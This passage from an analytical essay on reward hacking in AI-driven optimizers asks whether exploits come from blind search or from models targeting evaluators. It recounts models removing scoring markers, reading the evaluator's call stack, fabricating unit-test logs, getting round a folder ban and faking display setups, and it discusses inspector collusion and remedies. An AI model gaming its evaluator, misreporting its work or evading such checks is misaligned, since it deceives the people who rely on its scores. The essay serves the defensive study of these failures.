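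The instruction also makes an accident less likely, though still quite possible. An agent trying to fix false claims of tool use will mostly edit the code that handles tools, which is a natural place for such markers. It could lose them while rewriting that code, and the search would keep the result because of its perfect score. The agent might also have removed the markers on purpose because it believed they were causing the false claims. In Roth and colleagues' test, Gemini considered whether using the planted solution was the exploit it had been warned about, and decided it was legitimate.

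Models sometimes break explicit rules. When Roth and colleagues told agents not to read the admin folder, the log still flagged 18 of 437 runs, or 4%. In one, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script and then reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but not running them. Gemini accounted for 14 of the 18 runs and Claude Opus 5 for none. At least some of the DGM's agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so 4% may be too high an estimate for the DGM.

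Suppose the agent would lose the markers by accident in 1% of edits. The probability that the removal was targeted is then 80% if the agent would deliberately break the instruction in 4% of edits, and 33% if it would do so in 0.5%. A reasonable middle estimate is 60%, which leaves the case undetermined but leaning toward targeted exploitation. Removal in several cases would strengthen the argument only if the edits were independent, not inherited from a common ancestor.

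The missing record is the agent's reasoning just before the markers first disappeared. If the agent had identified the markers there as what the scoring function looked for, and such a statement is ten times as likely under targeting as under an accident, the probability of targeting would rise to 94%. If the markers had disappeared during a broad rewrite and the agent had never mentioned them in its reasoning, an accident would become the better explanation. The DGM's archive let the researchers trace what the agent had changed, but not why.

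Sakana also describes an agent that wrote a log of unit tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later took it as proof that its changes worked. Sakana calls this reward hacking too, but the DGM scored its agents on separate coding benchmarks, so a fake log would not obviously have raised the score. The agent probably fabricated the log without aiming at any target, and the episode adds little to the case about the markers.

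### What a run must record

Both verdicts are weak mainly because of missing records, and nobody can reliably reconstruct these after a run. An optimizer should save the following as it works:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every candidate and its parent, including failures | Where the exploit first appeared and how many similar attempts failed |
| The full prompt for each edit, with the model's version and settings | What the model knew, and whether it writes the exploit again in a replay |
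| The reasoning before each edit | Whether the model described the flaw before exploiting it |
| The files the model could open and those it did open | Whether it could have found the flaw in the evaluator's code |
| Raw outputs as well as scores, with the exact evaluator code | Whether a corrected evaluator would have accepted the candidate |

Failed attempts to game a metric are easy to discard, but discarding them loses important evidence. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR's researchers first inspected runs with unusually high scores. They then read every run in the task families where they had found cheating. This turned up far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not earned unusually high scores.

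Raw outputs matter because different events can produce the same score. In the CUDA case, "correct" could mean that the kernel had computed the answer or that the evaluator had found an old one left in memory. Running the saved kernel in freshly cleared memory and comparing its output with the original would show which had happened. In the DGM case, a researcher could use the original tool records to count false claims without relying on the markers.

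Summaries of a run are a poor substitute for the full log, because an automatic summary could easily leave out the one command that matters. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark of 169 agent logs that tests whether models can locate cheating. The logs average 264 commands, and the median log contains just one command that cheats. Claude Opus 5 did best at finding these commands, scoring 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

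The software that keeps these records should run outside the agent's control. The DGM's fake test log misled the agent, and it would also have misled an investigator who had no separate record showing that the tests never ran.

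## What each verdict means for systems built from AI services

An AI-driven optimizer is often one part of a larger system, such as a pipeline in which some models read documents, others write replies and others check the work. If such a system games its metric, its engineers can use the verdict to decide which part to change. The verdict is also some evidence about whether the parts are as limited as they look.

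### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made a detailed case for building advanced AI as *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task for a client (a person or another program). A high-level service such as aircraft design calls on narrower ones. Some services develop new services, so the whole collection could learn to do almost anything, even if no single system in it can. Much earlier writing on AI risk had assumed that very capable AI would be a single agent with long-range goals.

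An AI service can have broad knowledge without having broad goals. Translation, for example, benefits from some knowledge of chemistry, history and slang, but it is a bounded task that ends when the service returns the text. The service has nothing to gain from acquiring resources or preventing people from switching it off.

Drexler also argues that strong optimization can make a service safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because room for them would slow it down. Similarly, optimizing a translator for quality and efficiency should remove any capacity for unrelated planning, which uses computation without improving the translation. For this argument to hold, the objective must be limited in time and scope, and it must penalize resource use and side effects.

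When engineers combine services, they can test each one separately and have some criticize the work of others. They can also decide what information each service receives, which limits what it can pass on.

### Where the outer search enters

The engineering service that Drexler sketches is built around an outer search that generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the client's requirements. Developers can also use a search to improve a service, as Meta-Harness does when it rewrites the code around a model. A company could search over its whole pipeline, varying which services it calls and what instructions they get, and score each version by an outcome such as sales or customer ratings.

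Searching over a whole pipeline can easily break the conditions on safe optimization. Each service still has a narrow task, but the objective used to select among versions of the pipeline is very broad. Unlike a translation score, which depends on a text, a sales figure depends on everything that influences customers, so the search will keep any change that gets them to buy more.

If the search then finds an exploit, the best remedy depends on the verdict:

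| Verdict | Remedies likely to work | Remedies likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Fresh tasks, fewer scored candidates | Hiding the evaluator's code |
| Blind discovery | Repairing the flaw, varied protocols, a shorter search | Instructions to the model |
| Targeted exploitation | Limits on what the model can see, a model less inclined to game | More tasks with the same evaluator |
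| Search and model together | Both kinds of remedy, and keeping exploits out of the archive | Either kind alone |

### If the search was blind

A system can pursue the wrong target even if none of its services is an agent. Drexler points out that optimizing advice for its results also rewards persuading clients to take it. Suppose a search is choosing between two versions of a financial-advice service. Version A's plans are worth $1,000 to each client who follows them, and half the clients do. Version B's plans are worth $700, but its confident wording persuades 90% of clients to follow them. Clients who decline make their own plans, worth $800 each, but the search's score leaves out that value.

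The search scores version A at $500 per client and version B at $630, so it keeps B. But when we include the clients who declined, the average client gains $900 with A and only $710 with B. The writing model followed its prompt and the search compared two averages, yet the system now persuades people to take worse plans.

The remedy is to change the measurement. Drexler suggests optimizing for results assuming the client takes the advice, so that persuading more people doesn't raise the score. Version A would then win, with $1,000 against $700. If the score is an average over only the clients who accepted, though, it would also reward advice that appeals mainly to people with easy problems. Scoring each version's plans for the same set of clients, whether or not they accept, would avoid this.

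A score that leaves out resource use can push a system toward using more resources. Drexler calls such tendencies *tropisms*, like a plant's growth toward light, and compares them to the tendencies of an economy, which has no will of its own. In an example run from *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 was improving a harness that answered questions about documents. Its last three edits raised the number of parallel attempts at each question from three to six. The edits were legitimate and the model understood them, but a blind search could also have kept them, because the score measured accuracy and did not penalize computation.

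Fresh tasks and fewer queries are the usual protection against overfitting, and HarnessOpt-Bench uses both. The optimizer sees full results on the development tasks, only overall scores on the validation tasks, and nothing from the test tasks until it has submitted its final harness. It can request at most 100 evaluations on each of the development and validation sets, and the total number of task runs on each set can't exceed four times the set's size, which allows four complete evaluations. The document questions have 98 validation tasks. If four candidates all had a true accuracy of 50% on them and independent errors, the best would score about 5 points too high on average, compared with 16 points for the best of 1,000.

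*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark, lets the optimizer use 160 tasks and then scores the finished harness on 448 others. The best optimizer, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the held-out score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a human-designed harness.

Overfitting can't explain that gain, but a loophole could explain some of it, because the visible and held-out tasks come from the same five source benchmarks and use the same scoring methods. Several of these rely on judging models, so a harness that exploited a judge's weakness would keep its gain on the held-out tasks. On the office tasks, where judges apply rubrics, the nine optimizers changed the held-out score by between −0.6 and 3.3 points, so there was little gain for gaming to explain. Protocol changes like those in CHASE are a better check for such loopholes. Both benchmarks compare optimizers with the held-out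 data already protected, so they don't measure how much gaming the protection prevents.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several measurement remedies to AlphaEvolve users, including checking the winning programs on held-out data and using fixed random seeds in the evaluator. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but they also give the search one set of random conditions to overfit, so the held-out check should use new seeds. The page also suggests looking at running times, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer.

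The same page warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a constraint if breaking it raises the score by more than the penalty, and advises making the penalty much larger. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as giving a program that passes four of five tests 0.8 instead of rejecting it, because this helps the search make progress. Partial credit can also help a search build an exploit in small steps. Developers can follow both pieces of advice by ranking every valid program above every invalid one and using partial credit only to rank the invalid ones. Neither page reports how much gaming these measures prevent.

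### If the model aimed at the flaw

In targeted exploitation, a service with a supposedly bounded task has been modeling something outside that task. For example, a model asked to write a better scheduler has also inferred how the scheduler will be scored.

Stronger optimization would tend to preserve a service's ability to understand its evaluator, and might strengthen it, because the optimizer's objective is the evaluator's score and understanding the evaluator helps raise that score. The argument that optimization keeps services focused does not rule this out, since optimization removes abilities that use resources and don't help with the objective.

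Adding more test tasks of the same kind helps little here, because it reduces random error but doesn't remove the points gained from an exploit. Suppose an exploit adds 20 points to the score on any set of tasks. Going from 100 tasks to 10,000 cuts the standard error from about 5 points to 0.5, but the score is still 20 points too high.

Limiting what the model can see is more direct, but hiding the evaluator's file removes less information than it seems to. Drexler argues that information missing from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs, apart from what the system can infer. Nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics alone, but evaluators are much easier to guess, as the CloudCast programs that searched the call stack showed.

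Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see. It also recommends rejecting programs that use certain Python features, including the "inspect" and "sys" modules. This check would probably have caught the CloudCast programs, because Python code normally reads the call stack through one of those modules. HarnessOpt-Bench keeps the test data, account credentials and budget controls out of the optimizer's sandbox, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

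The best measurements of how well such limits work come from agents without an outer search. In Thaman's benchmark, restricting file access prevented about a third of the exploits, and adding three other defenses prevented most of the rest. The effect could be quite different in an optimizer that shows a model hundreds of scores.

The other approach is to change how the model tends to behave, by training it differently, replacing it or giving it new instructions. If AlphaEvolve keeps breaking a constraint, Google Cloud suggests stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid regardless of score. This could influence a model that was breaking the constraint on purpose, but it would do little about accidental violations, because the search selects on the score, not the description.

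### If both contributed

When the search and the model both contributed, either remedy alone can leave much of the risk in place. In the earlier invented example, each edit had a 2% chance of containing the exploit if the model could see the evaluator's code, and a 0.1% chance if it couldn't. The chance that the exploit appears at least once is then:

| | 20 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Code visible | 33% | Almost 100% |
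| Code hidden | 2% | 86% |

A team that hides the code but runs a long search will probably still get the exploit. If it instead leaves the code visible and stops after 20 edits, it has a one-in-three chance of getting the exploit and loses most of the benefit of searching.

Neither remedy stops an exploit from spreading once it has entered the archive. Vesper tries to prevent this by having a second agent inspect candidates and barring flagged ones from becoming parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tests Vesper on a geometry problem in which a program must place 26 circles inside a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634.

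Without the inspector, GPT-5.2-Codex wrote programs with absurd scores of more than 10 billion. With the inspector, the highest accepted score was 2.636. The inspector flagged 7.8% of programs in one setup and 16.6% in another where the coding agents could query a database of earlier attempts.

It is less clear whether inspection improved the search. The paper reports that it did for GPT-5.2-Codex, but its table shows a tie in one setup (2.636 with and without inspection) and a slightly worse result with inspection in the other (2.631 against 2.636). The cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini had no programs flagged, and its best scores were lower with inspection in both setups. Inspection also uses tokens, and GPT-5.2-Codex produced about a quarter fewer programs with it on the same budget. Each setup had only two runs, so the score differences could easily be chance. The paper gives no count of exploits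 in the runs without inspection, so we can't tell whether barring flagged programs as parents made later exploits rarer.

When reporting the best result from the runs without inspection, the researchers discarded every score above 3. If someone knows the limit on legitimate scores, a cutoff like this takes much less compute than a second agent that acts as an inspector. The inspector is more useful when no limit is known, or when an exploit produces a believable score.

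Inspection relies on one service checking another, and the checker might share the other's weaknesses or collude with it. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt by using many different systems, giving them different information, and running fixed models with no memory of earlier decisions. An AI-driven optimizer can undo some of these protections because its archive gives a model without memory a record of what worked before, and models often copy exploits they see in such records.

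The team may also use one model for several roles. Vesper's inspector was always GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so in some runs that model inspected programs it had written itself, and it flagged none of them. Leniency probably doesn't explain this, because the same model produced no absurd scores in the runs without inspection. The inspector could still have missed an exploit with a believable score.

### Whether attribution matters

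One argument for dismissing the question of responsibility is that a false score does the same harm whether the search or the model produced it, and repairing the evaluator removes the exploit in both cases. Zhong and colleagues have some of the best evidence for this view. In their loop, one model attacks an evaluator while another repairs it, and they note that patches fix "underlying vulnerabilities, not discovery methods".

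They used the relatively weak Gemini 3 Flash to repair the evaluator, then had stronger models attack it. Some attacks used exploits that people and other AI systems had already found and published:

| Benchmark | Attacker | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
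| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 39% | 17% |

On KernelBench, the repairs worked without anyone needing to know whether an exploit had begun as an accident. But all the KernelBench tasks in this test share one evaluator, so a repair made for one task protects the others. The final evaluator for the first task contained code from 13 other tasks and no repairs from its own. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, and repairs were much less effective there. The attackers in these tests also couldn't read the evaluator's code, which an inner model sometimes can.

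Fixing one flaw may leave others that agents can exploit. Zhong and colleagues told models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks. They succeeded on 323, many of them in more than one way. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Some agents installed fake packages, others started a fake display process, and others replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected ones.

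Knowing whether the search or the model was responsible for an exploit helps predict whether the optimizer will find the remaining flaws. If the search found the exploit by chance, finding the next one will take another accident, but a model that targeted one flaw can look for others, in this service and in any other service that uses the model.

Suppose a company runs 50 optimizers with the same inner model, each with a different evaluator. If one exploit was an accident that depended on a missing check, the company should see whether the other 49 evaluators lack the same check. If the model worked out the flaw itself, the company should worry about other kinds of flaws too, especially in evaluators whose code the model can read.

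Working out whether the search or the model is responsible still isn't always worth the effort. If a team can easily hide the evaluator, test on fresh tasks and repair the flaw, it should do all three without waiting for a verdict. An experiment like the 400-run comparison proposed earlier makes sense mainly when the remedies would take a lot of work or many systems depend on the same model.

### Whether one exploit counts against the services proposal

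A critic could treat targeted exploitation as evidence that bounded services don't stay bounded. In the CloudCast case, Gemini had a narrow job and wrote code that did things outside that job. The models in these optimizers are also general-purpose models prompted to do one task, so nobody has optimized away their other abilities. Ngo (2019) makes a broader criticism in *Comments on CAIS*. Ngo agrees that AI services will surpass people in many ways before a single superhuman AI does, but argues that the services will probably converge into something resembling one goal-directed agent.

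The proposal allows for failures like these. Drexler acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects harmful interactions between services to be routine. One of the warnings is about a system with internet access that learns to maximize the money flowing into an account. It might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from falling prices. A service that exploits its evaluator is a much milder failure of the same kind.

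A model can also target its evaluator without a long-range goal. The CloudCast programs were attempts to improve the score on the current task, and nothing about them suggests an aim beyond it. A service that gave up some of its current score for a later benefit would be more worrying. For example, an inner model might leave instructions in the archive for later copies of itself, even though doing so made the program it was writing score worse. A model with no goal beyond its current task would have no reason to do this.

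A single targeted exploit counts against the idea that optimization alone will keep services focused, at least when the evaluator is flawed. It is much weaker evidence against building AI from services, because a single agent with the same skills and access could exploit the same flaw. With separate services, engineers can replace the model that writes the edits, restrict what it sees and test it separately. They lose part of that advantage if one model fills most of the roles, because a replacement for the editing model may then have the same weaknesses as the judge.
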